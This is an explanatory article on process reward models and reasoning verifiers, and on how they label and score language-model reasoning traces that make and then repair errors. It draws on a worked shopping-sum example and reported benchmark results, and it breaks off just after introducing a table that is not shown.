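# Verifiers that check whether reasoning errors are caught and repaired

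## What is a reasoning verifier, and what does it mean to credit a repaired error?

A reasoning verifier is a program, usually itself a language model, that grades the reasoning another language model writes out before its answer. Developers use the grades to choose among several answers, to steer a model while it is still writing, and as a reward in training. Most verifiers that grade reasoning step by step rely on an assumption from textbook mathematics that one wrong step invalidates everything built on it. This assumption often fails for reasoning models, which write long passages of reasoning before they answer, because they make an error, correct it some lines later and continue from the corrected figure. A recovery-aware verifier gives a score that depends on whether the model finds and repairs its errors, not only on whether each step is valid.

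### Chains of thought and thinking traces

The written working that a verifier checks goes back to a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt lead a large model to write a series of intermediate reasoning steps before its answer. They called this series a "chain of thought". With just eight examples, Google's PaLM model reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

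Those early chains were short and ran in one direction. A thinking trace is the longer text that a reasoning model writes before its final response, including its checks, detours and corrections. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how one such model was trained. The training template had the model put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and the format right, not on the content of the reasoning. During training, the traces grew longer, accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where the model reconsiders what it has written.

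A small invented trace shows the pattern. Ana buys 4 pens at 3 pounds each and 3 notebooks at 5 pounds each, and pays with a 50-pound note. How much change does she get? The model writes:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 pounds.
2. The notebooks cost 3 × 5 = 18 pounds.
3. The total is 12 + 18 = 30 pounds.
4. Wait, 3 × 5 is 15, not 18.
5. The total is 12 + 15 = 27 pounds.
6. The change is 50 − 27 = 23 pounds.

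The answer is right although step 2 is wrong. Step 4 is a reflection, a passage in which the model re-examines something it has already written. This reflection leads to a repair, since the later steps use 15 instead of 18 and the answer no longer depends on the mistake. The trace also backtracks a little, dropping the total of 30 and resuming from the price of the notebooks.

Researchers define verification and backtracking slightly differently. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) counts both among four habits that help a model improve through reinforcement learning. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) adopts definitions from that work, in which backtracking covers any return to an earlier stage, whether to fix a mistake or to try another route. The labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) are stricter. They reserve "backtracking" for abandoning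 a line of reasoning that has failed, and use "verification" for the check alone.

Reflection is much more common than repair. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the reflections that came after a model's first candidate answer and found that over 90% left that answer unchanged. These reflections confirmed both right and wrong answers. The count excludes repairs made before the first candidate answer, such as step 4 in Ana's trace. Still, a verifier that credited every "wait" would mostly reward the model for confirming an answer it had already given.

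### Grading the answer and grading the steps

The simplest grade is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A grader can check this by comparing the answer with a known one or, for a program, by running a set of tests. An outcome reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation. A process reward model (PRM) instead scores each step, which is one segment of the trace, often a paragraph.

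Whether feedback on outcomes or on steps is better depends on the goal. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early comparison, separated errors in the final answer from errors in the working. Outcome feedback was an efficient way to reduce wrong answers, while step feedback, or something that approximated it, helped produce sound working.

In best-of-N selection, the most common use of a verifier, a model samples N answers to a question and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) sampled 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter model on 500 competition problems. Accuracy was 39.4% when they took the most frequent answer, 40.4% when they selected with an outcome reward model, and 44.5% when they selected with their PRM. But in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models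 in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) selected among eight answers from a stronger mathematics model, and none of their first PRMs beat a majority vote on average.

Ranking whole answers requires combining each answer's step scores into one score. Wang and colleagues took the lowest step score, while Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores. Under either rule, a low score on step 2 lowers the score of Ana's whole trace, whatever happens in step 4. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, used the score at the final step, so a trace that recovers from an early error can still score well.

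A verifier can also intervene while the model is writing. In the step-by-step search that Yang and colleagues ran, the model proposed several versions of the next step, the system kept the one with the highest score, and the model continued from there. Beam search does the same with several partial solutions at once. When the verifier scores step 2 during a search, step 4 does not exist yet, and whether it ever will depends on the model. In best-of-N, the traces are already finished, so a verifier could in principle read to the end before judging step 2, though many do not. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains that a PRM built on an ordinary language model computes each score only from the text up to that point.

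Reinforcement learning is the third use, and much of the work on recovery relies on one method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them. Each answer's "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from it, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Under an outcome reward, every token (a word or a fragment of one) in an answer receives the same advantage, so training encourages the slip in step 2 of Ana's trace as much as the correction in step 4. If all the answers in a group are wrong, the rewards are identical and the advantages are zero. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning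 Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, give this as a reason for wanting step scores, because the final answer offers nothing to learn from on the hardest problems. In the version of GRPO with step scores, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. A high score on step 4 therefore also raises the advantage of step 2, which contains the mistake that step 4 corrects.

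### Where the step labels come from

A PRM learns its scores from labelled examples, and for a long time the standard labels came from people. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human judgments on individual steps of solutions to competition mathematics problems. Gan and colleagues point out that the annotators stopped at the first error and left the rest of the solution unlabelled. This is the first-error convention. *AutoPRM* (2024) used a harsher form, in which annotators looked for the first significant error and every step after it was labelled "incorrect".

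The convention responds to the difficulty of labeling steps that follow an error. In step 3 of Ana's trace, the addition 12 + 18 = 30 is correct, but 30 is not what Ana's shopping costs, so two careful annotators could label the step differently. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) gives this sort of ambiguity as the reason for training only on the position of the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) formalizes the convention. It labels the text up to a given step, called a prefix, instead of the step alone, and stipulates that a prefix containing an error can never become correct again when more text follows. This rule causes few problems for short solutions. Yang and colleagues note that models which write short chains lack the ability to reflect, so the steps after a mistake are likely to be wrong anyway. Under the same definition,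 Ana's trace is incorrect from step 2 to the end, including the line with the right answer.

Human labels are expensive, and the usual substitute is the Monte Carlo label. Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which a computer can estimate without any judgment about the step itself. It cuts the solution off after step *t*, has a model write *K* continuations from there, and compares their final answers *a*₁, …, *a*_K with the known answer *a*\*. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed:

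$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds:

$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\ \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

Suppose a model continues Ana's trace eight times from the end of step 2, and in five of those continuations it catches the slip and arrives at 23. The soft label of step 2 is then 5/8, or 0.625, and the hard label is 1, the same as for a faultless step. If a weaker model never caught the slip, both labels for the same step would be 0.

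Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step, as did Zhang and colleagues, which takes a lot of computation on long traces. Yang and colleagues needed about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to label close to a million steps this way for a comparison. The first-error convention also persists with Monte Carlo labels. Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after the first one labelled 0, reasoning that validity no longer matters once an error has occurred.

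### Three questions about the same step

Verifiers may all score a step between 0 and 1, but the score can measure different things. It can measure validity, which is whether the step itself is correct given the problem and the previous steps. It can measure whether the reasoning so far contains an unresolved error, meaning one that the current line of reasoning still depends on. Or it can measure the chance of success, which is how likely the model is to reach the correct answer from here. These three measures differ in Ana's trace.

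| Step | Valid in itself? | Unresolved error after this step? | Chance of success from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pens: 12 | Yes | No | High |
| 2. Notebooks: 18 | No | Yes | Depends on whether the model will catch the slip |
| 3. Total: 30 | As an addition, yes; as Ana's total, no | Yes | As after step 2 |
| 4. Notebooks: 15, not 18 | Yes | No | High |
| 5. Total: 27 | Yes | No | High |
| 6. Change: 23 | Yes | No | The answer is already correct |

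Whether to record the error as unresolved after step 4 is a judgment call. The trace has replaced 18 with 15, but the old total of 30 remains, so a strict annotator might wait for step 5 before marking the error resolved. The choice would matter if the model had written step 4 and then computed 50 − 30 = 20. Step 4 would still be correct, but the answer would depend on the wrong price. Noticing an error and repairing it are separate events, so a verifier that checks only the sentence beginning with "wait" cannot tell whether the model repaired the error.

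Researchers disagree about which of these a PRM ought to measure. Zhang and colleagues hold that it should judge whether the current step is correct, and that a model which predicts future success is instead a "value model". They argue that Monte Carlo labels bring the prediction of future success into PRM training. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, make a similar argument: a step's correctness depends on the reasoning and should not change with the model that continues it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the text so far. That probability is useful for deciding which branch of a search to pursue, but it is a poor guide to whether step 2 contains a mistake.

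The distinction also shows up in measurements. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench, where the verifier must locate the first wrong step or report that there is none. The PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K scored 56.5 out of 100, and the one trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo examples scored 40.1. In best-of-eight selection, the Monte Carlo PRM did slightly better, with an average accuracy of 65.9% against 64.9%. That difference is weak evidence by itself, especially since a majority vote beat both with 66.2%. But the gap on ProcessBench is large, and it is in the direction one would expect if Monte Carlo labels teach a model to predict success and not to find mistakes.

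Neither validity nor the chance of success fully captures a repair. A verifier that checks validity can mark step 4 as true without recording that it corrected an earlier error. A verifier that estimates the chance of success may already score step 2 well if the model usually catches such slips, so the score has little room to rise when the correction arrives. Tracking unresolved errors does capture the repair, because the error becomes unresolved at step 2 and is resolved at step 4. Gan and colleagues' verifier estimates the probability that the reasoning currently maintained contains no unresolved error, and a later step can raise that probability again. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* tracks something similar, but once it has counted an error, a later correction cannot clear it.

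A verifier can credit a repaired error without calling the error correct. In Ana's sum, step 2 can stay labeled as a wrong claim about 3 × 5 while the state of the reasoning recovers at step 4. Methods called recovery-aware verification differ in which of the three quantities they estimate, and some mix two. Two methods may therefore give the same line a score of 0.9 but be measuring different things.

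## Why do standard process reward models misjudge reasoning that corrects itself?

Standard PRMs approve solutions that make and correct a mistake less often than solutions that never go wrong, even when both reach the right answer. Yang and colleagues measured the gap with two sets of solutions that all ended in correct answers, one with no wrong steps and one with wrong steps that were later corrected. Three publicly available PRMs judged whether each solution was correct, and their accuracy was as follows.

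| PRM | Error-free solutions | Self-corrected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Neither set contains a wrong answer, so a verifier that approved everything would score 1.00 on both. The test measures how often a PRM rejects a good solution, but not whether it can tell a repaired error from one that made the answer wrong.

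Some of the Qwen PRM's lead on self-corrected solutions is probably due to leniency. On a separate set of 800 solutions with a label for every step, it passed 97% of the correct steps, but more than a third of the steps it passed were wrong. The Math-Shepherd PRM passed only 38% of the correct steps, and 86% of the steps it passed were right. Self-corrected solutions also tend to be longer and to come from harder problems, which may lower a PRM's accuracy regardless of how well it judges repairs.

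Still, a fall from 0.79 to 0.27 is hard to explain by length alone. At least four factors contribute, and they don't all move scores in the same direction.

### Training data that stops at the first error

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) ended the labels of PRM800K at the first mistake for practical reasons. The step labels then added only the mistake's location to what outcome labels provide, which kept the comparison between the two clean. Stopping there also kept labelling costs down, because a labeller who cannot simply check the answer has to find a mistake anyway before calling a solution wrong.

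As a result, PRM800K never shows a correct step following a wrong one. Repaired solutions were probably rare anyway, because Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers convincing solutions with wrong final answers, and only 14% of the solutions in the dataset reach the correct answer. A PRM trained on this data has examples of right and wrong steps only after right ones, so its score for step 4 of Ana's trace is an extrapolation.

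Such a PRM can still accept a detour. In one solution from Lightman and colleagues, the model is looking for an odd number, finds 4, writes that 4 is not odd, and goes on to find 17. Their PRM approved the whole solution, but every line of the detour is true, so there was no error to repair.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) formalizes the underlying assumption as two axioms. The answer is correct if every step is correct, and incorrect if any step is incorrect. Ana's trace reaches the right answer despite the error in step 2, so it would break the second axiom if step 2 counted as incorrect. Under the paper's definition, step 2 counts as correct, because at least one correct solution contains it. The same assumption can therefore lead to opposite mistakes, either calling steps 4 to 6 wrong because step 2 is wrong, or calling step 2 right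 because the answer is right.

To measure the effect of truncation, Yang and colleagues trained PRMs on the same solutions with and without the labels after the first error, then used each PRM to choose among 64 answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy was 78.0% with truncated labels and 79.2% with full ones. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, accuracy was 20.0% with truncated labels and 23.3% with full ones, a difference of one problem. They then gave the truncated version extra solutions until both PRMs had the same number of labels. The gap on MATH500 disappeared, but the truncated version was two problems behind on AIME. On MATH500, at least, most of the loss in accuracy seems to come from having fewer labels rather than from the lack of repairs in the training data.

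Gan and colleagues tested the assumption more directly by preventing their verifier from returning to a valid state after an error. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points in best-of-N selection and by 3.3 points in beam search. Both drops are much smaller than you would expect from the gaps in the table above.

### Combining the step scores

Even a PRM that scores every step sensibly can reject a repaired trace. Suppose it gives the six steps of Ana's trace 0.95, 0.10, 0.08, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.95. The two low scores fall on the wrong price and the wrong total, and the scores recover once the model has corrected the price. Suppose also that a rival solution gets both prices and the total right but ends with the error 50 − 27 = 33. The PRM gives its four steps 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30, rating the last line as probably wrong.

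| Rule for combining scores | Ana's repaired trace (answer 23, right) | Rival solution (answer 33, wrong) | Selected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.08 | 0.30 | 33 |
| Product | 0.006 | 0.26 | 33 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.79 | 33 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.30 | 23 |

Three of the four rules select the wrong answer. The minimum and the product cannot rise as a trace gets longer, so nothing the model writes after step 3 can make up for the low scores. The mean can rise, but it also gives little weight to a decisive error at the end of an otherwise correct solution.

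The product of step scores also penalizes long traces. In Yang and colleagues' data, solutions averaged about 7 steps on grade-school problems and 26 on AIME. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.70 for 7 steps and 0.26 for 26, although neither solution contains an error. Lightman and colleagues noted this bias but had little reason to worry about it, because the product gave 78.2% accuracy and the minimum 77.6% when they selected among 1,860 tidy solutions per problem.

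Using the last score avoids these problems, but only if that score reflects the whole trace. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the minimum and product worked better with labels from humans or from a language model acting as judge. This is probably because a Monte Carlo score forecasts whether the final answer will be correct, so the last forecast draws on the most information, whereas a score for the validity of the last step may not reflect errors in earlier steps. Relying on the last score also risks reducing the PRM to an answer checker. In four of the public PRMs they examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in over 40% of responses, which they interpreted as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome.

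The last-step rule also does not make up for truncated training data. Gan and colleagues applied it to a PRM trained on part of PRM800K and used the PRM to select among answers from each of six models. For five of them, the PRM's choice was right more often than a single random answer. For the sixth, which was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a random answer was right 51.6% of the time and the PRM's choice only 46.0%. Because 51.6% is surprisingly low for a model of this kind on MATH500, a length limit may have cut off many traces, and part of the failure could be that the PRM scored unfinished traces higher.

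### Monte Carlo labels err in the opposite direction

Monte Carlo labeling has no first-error rule, but it still handles repairs badly because it gives a wrong step, such as Ana's step 2, a good label when the continuations fix it. As a model gets better at correcting itself, this method labels more of its wrong steps as correct.

Xie and colleagues measured this against human labels from PRM800K, using F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Labels based on continuations from a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.52. When a second model read the successful continuations and discounted those that explicitly corrected the step, the score rose to 0.69. Across seven continuation models, the gain was between 3 and 16 points. Without this discounting, the best score was 0.70, from the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. This fits the idea that weaker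 models correct fewer bad steps, but the pattern is inconsistent, since a 32-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 7-billion one.

A PRM trained on the corrected labels also scored higher on ProcessBench than one trained on the raw labels (44.3 versus 30.4).

Zhang and colleagues tried requiring from one to seven of a step's eight continuations to succeed before labeling the step correct. As the threshold rose, results got worse both in locating errors and in selecting answers. This is probably because Monte Carlo labels also mark some correct steps as wrong. On a hard problem, many continuations from a correct step fail, so a stricter threshold mislabels more of those steps. Labels are also noisier for long traces. When Yang and colleagues had two different models label the same 1,000 solutions, the labels agreed on 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

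Training labels alone evidently do not determine whether a PRM will be too harsh or too lenient. The Math-Shepherd PRM, which was trained on Monte Carlo labels, was the harshest of the three on self-corrected solutions. But when Yang and colleagues trained their own PRM on the Math-Shepherd data, it was too lenient, passing 99% of correct steps but also many wrong ones.

### Thinking traces look different from tidy solutions

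Most PRMs were trained on short, orderly solutions. Lightman and colleagues, for example, trained their generator to put each step on its own line. A thinking trace contains abandoned assumptions, repeated subgoals and guesses that the model never follows up. Yang and colleagues found that their reflective solutions had more steps, and longer ones, than those in the public training sets. A PRM may therefore score a trace unreliably because the text is unfamiliar, even if the trace contains no error.

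In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem before building a PRM for thinking traces. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to score traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini Flash Thinking on the same 1,000 questions, averaging the step scores in each trace. DeepSeek-R1's traces scored higher on average, but the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. Zou and colleagues conclude that the PRM struggles to separate good traces from bad ones. That is a strong conclusion, because they had no independent measure of how much better one model's traces were. If the traces were about equally good, the scores should overlap.

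In the other experiment, Zou and colleagues had four PRMs each rank 59,000 Gemini traces, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on each PRM's top 1,000. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 random traces and on 1,000 human-curated ones. The table gives the resulting models' accuracy in percent. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Source of the 1,000 traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
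|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring final responses only | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| Human curation | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |

No PRM matched human curation overall, and the Math-Shepherd selection did worse than the random one on all four tests. The Skywork selection beat the random one on the larger tests and trailed it on AIME by only one problem in 2024 and two in 2025, with each problem worth 3.3 points. The 72-billion-parameter PRM tied with human curation on AIME 2024 and came within two points of it on MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond.

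Question difficulty is also a confound. A PRM that ranks traces by average score will probably favour easy questions, where few steps look doubtful. Easy questions may make poor training material, no matter how well the PRM judges the reasoning.

The row for final responses gives the most direct evidence about form, because the same PRM scored only the tidy write-up that follows each thinking trace. Its scores separated the two source models more clearly. The fine-tuned model solved one more problem on AIME 2024 and the same number on AIME 2025, and gained 0.8 points on MATH500. The direction of these changes supports the explanation, but the effect is small.

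How a trace is split into steps seems to matter even less. Yang and colleagues split the traces of a small reasoning model in two ways, at blank lines and at words that signal reflection, and had the three public PRMs select among ten answers per AIME problem. Changing the splitting method changed no PRM's accuracy by more than one problem.

### Newer reward models

In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) let a PRM read the rest of the solution before judging a step. Without the later steps, their model put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases and missed it in another 13.2%. With the later steps, it misplaced the error in 15.7% of cases. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to exploratory steps that look like errors until later reasoning follows up on them. Removing the later steps also lowered the model's ProcessBench score from 72.3 to 56.3.

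This is good evidence that PRMs given only the steps up to the current one misclassify detours as errors, but it is weaker evidence about repairs. To train the model, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues inserted errors into solutions and carried their effects through the remaining steps. The original text from PRM800K stops at the wrong step, so they generated new endings and kept only those with wrong final answers. The model is therefore given the steps that follow an error, but its training examples were built so that errors go unrepaired. Including later steps also raised token use by 72% in step-by-step search, because the system has to complete every candidate before scoring it.

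*The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a June 2026 paper, sets this problem aside by limiting its main method to reasoning without reflection or backtracking. An appendix sketches an extension that treats the reasoning as a graph whose nodes the model can change or delete, so that a correction could remove an error from the graph's current state.

### The case for the strict convention

A wrong step is still wrong after the model corrects it, and knowing where it is can help a student, a developer looking for weaknesses, or anyone checking a proof without a known answer. The convention also worked well on the solutions it was designed for. On recent science and mathematics exams, Lightman and colleagues' PRM selected the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

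The stronger argument is that a right answer is poor evidence that an error was repaired. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with correct answers and found that a substantial share contained faulty reasoning, with a larger share on harder problems. They also collected the 521 ProcessBench solutions that had a right answer but a wrong step. Most public PRMs correctly identified the first wrong step in fewer than a third of these solutions. The best, Zhang and colleagues' own 72-billion-parameter model, did so in 58%.

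*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a PRM that caught 91% of circular arguments but only 49%, about chance, of solutions that skipped a crucial inference and still reached the right conclusion. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that PRMs often give high scores to plausible wrong steps, partly because correct steps outnumber incorrect ones in their training data. Labelling only up to the first error adds to that imbalance, because each flawed solution then contributes a single wrong step after a run of correct ones.

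A PRM can be too harsh on repaired traces and too lenient on unrepaired ones, and making it more lenient overall would worsen the second problem. *OPV* (2025), a verifier for long traces, is prompted to count an apparently wrong step as correct if a later revision is accurate and reasonable. Under that rule, the verifier has to establish that the revision fixed the error and that the answer is not right by luck. The strict convention avoids this difficulty because it ignores everything after the mistake.

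## How should the steps after an error be labelled?

A verifier can learn to credit repairs only if its training data has labels for the steps after an error, and those labels are hard to define. In an example from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a model drops a pair of brackets from a logical expression and then correctly simplifies parts of the wrong expression. It is unclear whether to label these later steps correct, because each may follow from the one before even though they all concern the wrong expression. The project avoided this ambiguity by discarding everything after the first error.

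Yang and colleagues keep the steps after an error and label each one by whether it still builds on the error, mainly to credit the step that repairs it. Xie and colleagues keep Monte Carlo labels but stop a later repair from making the incorrect step look correct.

### Error Propagation and Error Cessation

Yang and colleagues use a language model as a judge to score every step 0 or 1. A step that contains a mistake of its own gets 0. A sound step that follows a mistake also gets 0 if it builds on the earlier error without correcting it or taking a new approach, a rule called Error Propagation. Under Error Cessation, the step gets 1 if it corrects the error or starts a new approach that is free of it.

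Ana's six steps get 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Step 2 has the wrong price for the notebooks. Step 3 adds correctly but uses that price, so it also gets 0. Step 4 corrects the price and gets 1, as do the two steps that build on the correction. Each label records whether the trace contains an unresolved error at that point.

Under these rules, a step does not get a 1 just for rechecking earlier work. Yang and colleagues reproduce an 11-step solution in which a model has to find the second-fastest of five runners and computes one speed as 4 / 2.5 = 0.625 instead of 1.6. Steps 7 and 8 both begin with "wait" and recheck the figures, but they confirm the wrong ranking, so both get 0. Step 9 identifies the division error and gets 1.

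The paper's stated rule and its judge's prompt can lead to different labels for the same step. Suppose that after step 3, Ana's trace included a correct recheck of the pens, 4 × 3 = 12. This check neither uses the wrong price nor corrects it. Under the stated rule, only steps that build on the error are wrong. The judge's prompt is stricter and gives 0 to any step that neither makes a proper correction nor brings in a new idea, so a correct check made while an error is outstanding would count as wrong.

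Under the prompt's third rule, the last step of a solution gets 1 if its answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. This rule is important for interpreting the results.

### From labels to a verifier

Yang and colleagues wanted each step to be a coherent unit of reasoning, which line breaks do not guarantee. They took about 2,000 published long solutions, replaced the line breaks with spaces and had language models divide the text again by content. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these solutions so that it would mark its steps as it wrote. The judge labelled this model's solutions to competition problems, which gave 1.7 million samples for training a 7-billion-parameter PRM.

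The quality of the labels depends heavily on which model is the judge. Human checkers accepted an annotation only if both its label and its explanation were reasonable. They accepted 96.3% of the annotations from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, 72.6% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% from GPT-4o. The figure for o1 may be a little high because the checkers saw its label and explanation before deciding, instead of labelling the steps themselves. But GPT-4o scored about 30 points lower under the same procedure, so applying the rules seems to require a strong reasoning model.

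On the test set with a label for every step, the new PRM reached an F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the next best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. This comparison favours the new PRM because o1 and the human annotators labelled the test set under the same rules as its training data. A lenient verifier can also get a high F1 on this test set. A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data scored 0.758 even though 39% of the steps it passed were wrong.

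Selecting answers is a fairer test because whether the final answer is right doesn't depend on how the steps are labelled. The table shows accuracy in percent. OlympiadBench is a set of competition-level problems.

| Test | New PRM | Best other PRM |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, best of 64 | 81.6 | 77.8 |
| AIME 2024, best of 64 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| OlympiadBench, best of 64 | 51.0 | 45.8 |
| GSM8K, best of 64 | 95.0 | 95.4 |
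| MATH500, step-by-step search with 8 candidates | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| AIME 2024, step-by-step search with 8 candidates | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2024, best of 10 from a small reasoning model | 53.3 | 36.7 |

The result in the last row is the most impressive because Yang and colleagues chose the ten candidates so that at most two were correct, so a random choice would succeed at most 20% of the time. The gain on OlympiadBench is also large, at about 35 of 675 problems. The gains in step-by-step search, where the PRM has to judge unfinished reasoning, are much smaller, at five problems on MATH500 and one on AIME.

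### How much do the labels after the error contribute?

Yang and colleagues rank the candidates by the score of the last step, whose training label records only whether the answer is right. Their best-of-N results therefore largely measure how well the PRM checks answers. Labels on repairs can help only indirectly, for example by teaching the PRM to follow the reasoning through to the end.

Their comparison with first-error truncation was described earlier for 64 candidates. The table adds the results for fewer candidates, with the number of labels equalised.

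| Candidates | MATH500, truncated | MATH500, all steps | AIME 2024, truncated | AIME 2024, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| 16 | 78.8 | 77.6 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| 32 | 79.2 | 78.6 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| 64 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 16.7 | 23.3 |

On MATH500, each PRM is sometimes ahead, while on AIME the PRM trained on all steps leads by one or two problems throughout. A label from after an error thus seems to help about as much as one from before it. The later labels are still useful because they come from solutions that the researchers have already generated and that the judge has to process anyway.

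Even the small lead on AIME may have little to do with repairs. If a solution goes wrong before its last step, truncation removes the last step from the training data. The truncated PRM was therefore trained on fewer examples of last steps with wrong answers, even though its choices depended on last-step scores. A cleaner experiment would drop the steps between the first error and the last step, but keep the last step and its label.

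The comparison with Monte Carlo labels avoids this problem, because a Monte Carlo label on the last step also amounts to checking the answer. Yang and colleagues trained two PRMs on the same solutions, with about a million labelled steps each. In best-of-64 selection on MATH500, the PRM with judge labels reached 78.6% and the one with Monte Carlo labels 76.0%. With candidates from a Llama model, the figures were 51.8% and 43.6%. The judge's labels were clearly better, but the labellers differed as well as the labelling rules. A strong reasoning model produced the judge labels, while the Monte Carlo labels came from eight continuations per step by a 7-billion-parameter model. A strong judge following the first-error convention might have achieved much of the same gain.

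### Stopping a repair from excusing the error

In the earlier example, five of eight continuations from Ana's step 2 corrected the wrong price and reached 23, so the hard Monte Carlo label for that step was 1.

Xie and colleagues have a language model read each successful continuation and decide whether it succeeded by revising the step in question. If so, the continuation no longer counts as evidence that the step was right. Let *R*ₖ(*t*) be 1 if continuation *k* explicitly corrects step *t*, and 0 otherwise. The hard label then becomes

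$$\tilde{y}_t = \max_k\ \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*]\,\bigl(1 - R_k(t)\bigr)$$

If all five successful continuations correct the notebook price, the label of step 2 falls from 1 to 0. If even one succeeds without a correction, the label stays at 1. A continuation that switches from 18 to 15 without saying so might therefore keep the incorrect step labelled 1, because the check looks for explicit revisions.

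Step 3 is harder to label. The judge is prompted to count a correction against a step only if the flaw originated in that step. A continuation that changes the notebook price is correcting step 2, so step 3, which adds 12 and 18 properly, would probably keep a label of 1. But if the model never corrects the price, every continuation from step 3 fails and the step is labelled 0. The label on a step that inherits an error therefore still depends on which model writes the continuations, although the method was meant to remove that dependence.

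The method can also credit a repair. Step 4 gets a label of 1 because continuations from it succeed without revising it. But the training data probably contained few repairs. Xie and colleagues generated their 128,000 solutions with Qwen2.5 models, which are not long-form reasoning models, and the solutions averaged only about eight steps.

The rise in label F1 from 0.52 to 0.69 is a large gain for a simple filter. However, the human labels stop at the first error, so these scores don't measure how well the method labels later steps, such as 3 and 4.

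### Relabelling with the verifier's own scores

The reflection check cannot rescue a correct step whose continuations all fail, since there is no successful continuation to examine. Xie and colleagues instead use the PRM to clean up its own training labels. They train it on the corrected labels and have it score every step again. Where the new score *r* differs from the current label by more than a threshold δ, the score replaces the label:

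$$\tilde{y}_t^{\,\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - \tilde{y}_t| > \delta \\ \tilde{y}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then retrain the PRM and repeat the process for three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For example, a correct step with a label of 0 and a score of 0.85 gets a new label of 0.85.

The procedure assumes that a large disagreement more often comes from a bad label than from a bad score. Xie and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the reflection check leaves fairly few wrong labels. But the procedure adds no new evidence about any step, so any mistake the PRM makes consistently ends up in the labels too.

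ProcessBench draws on four sets of problems, and the table gives the PRM's F1 on each after every stage.

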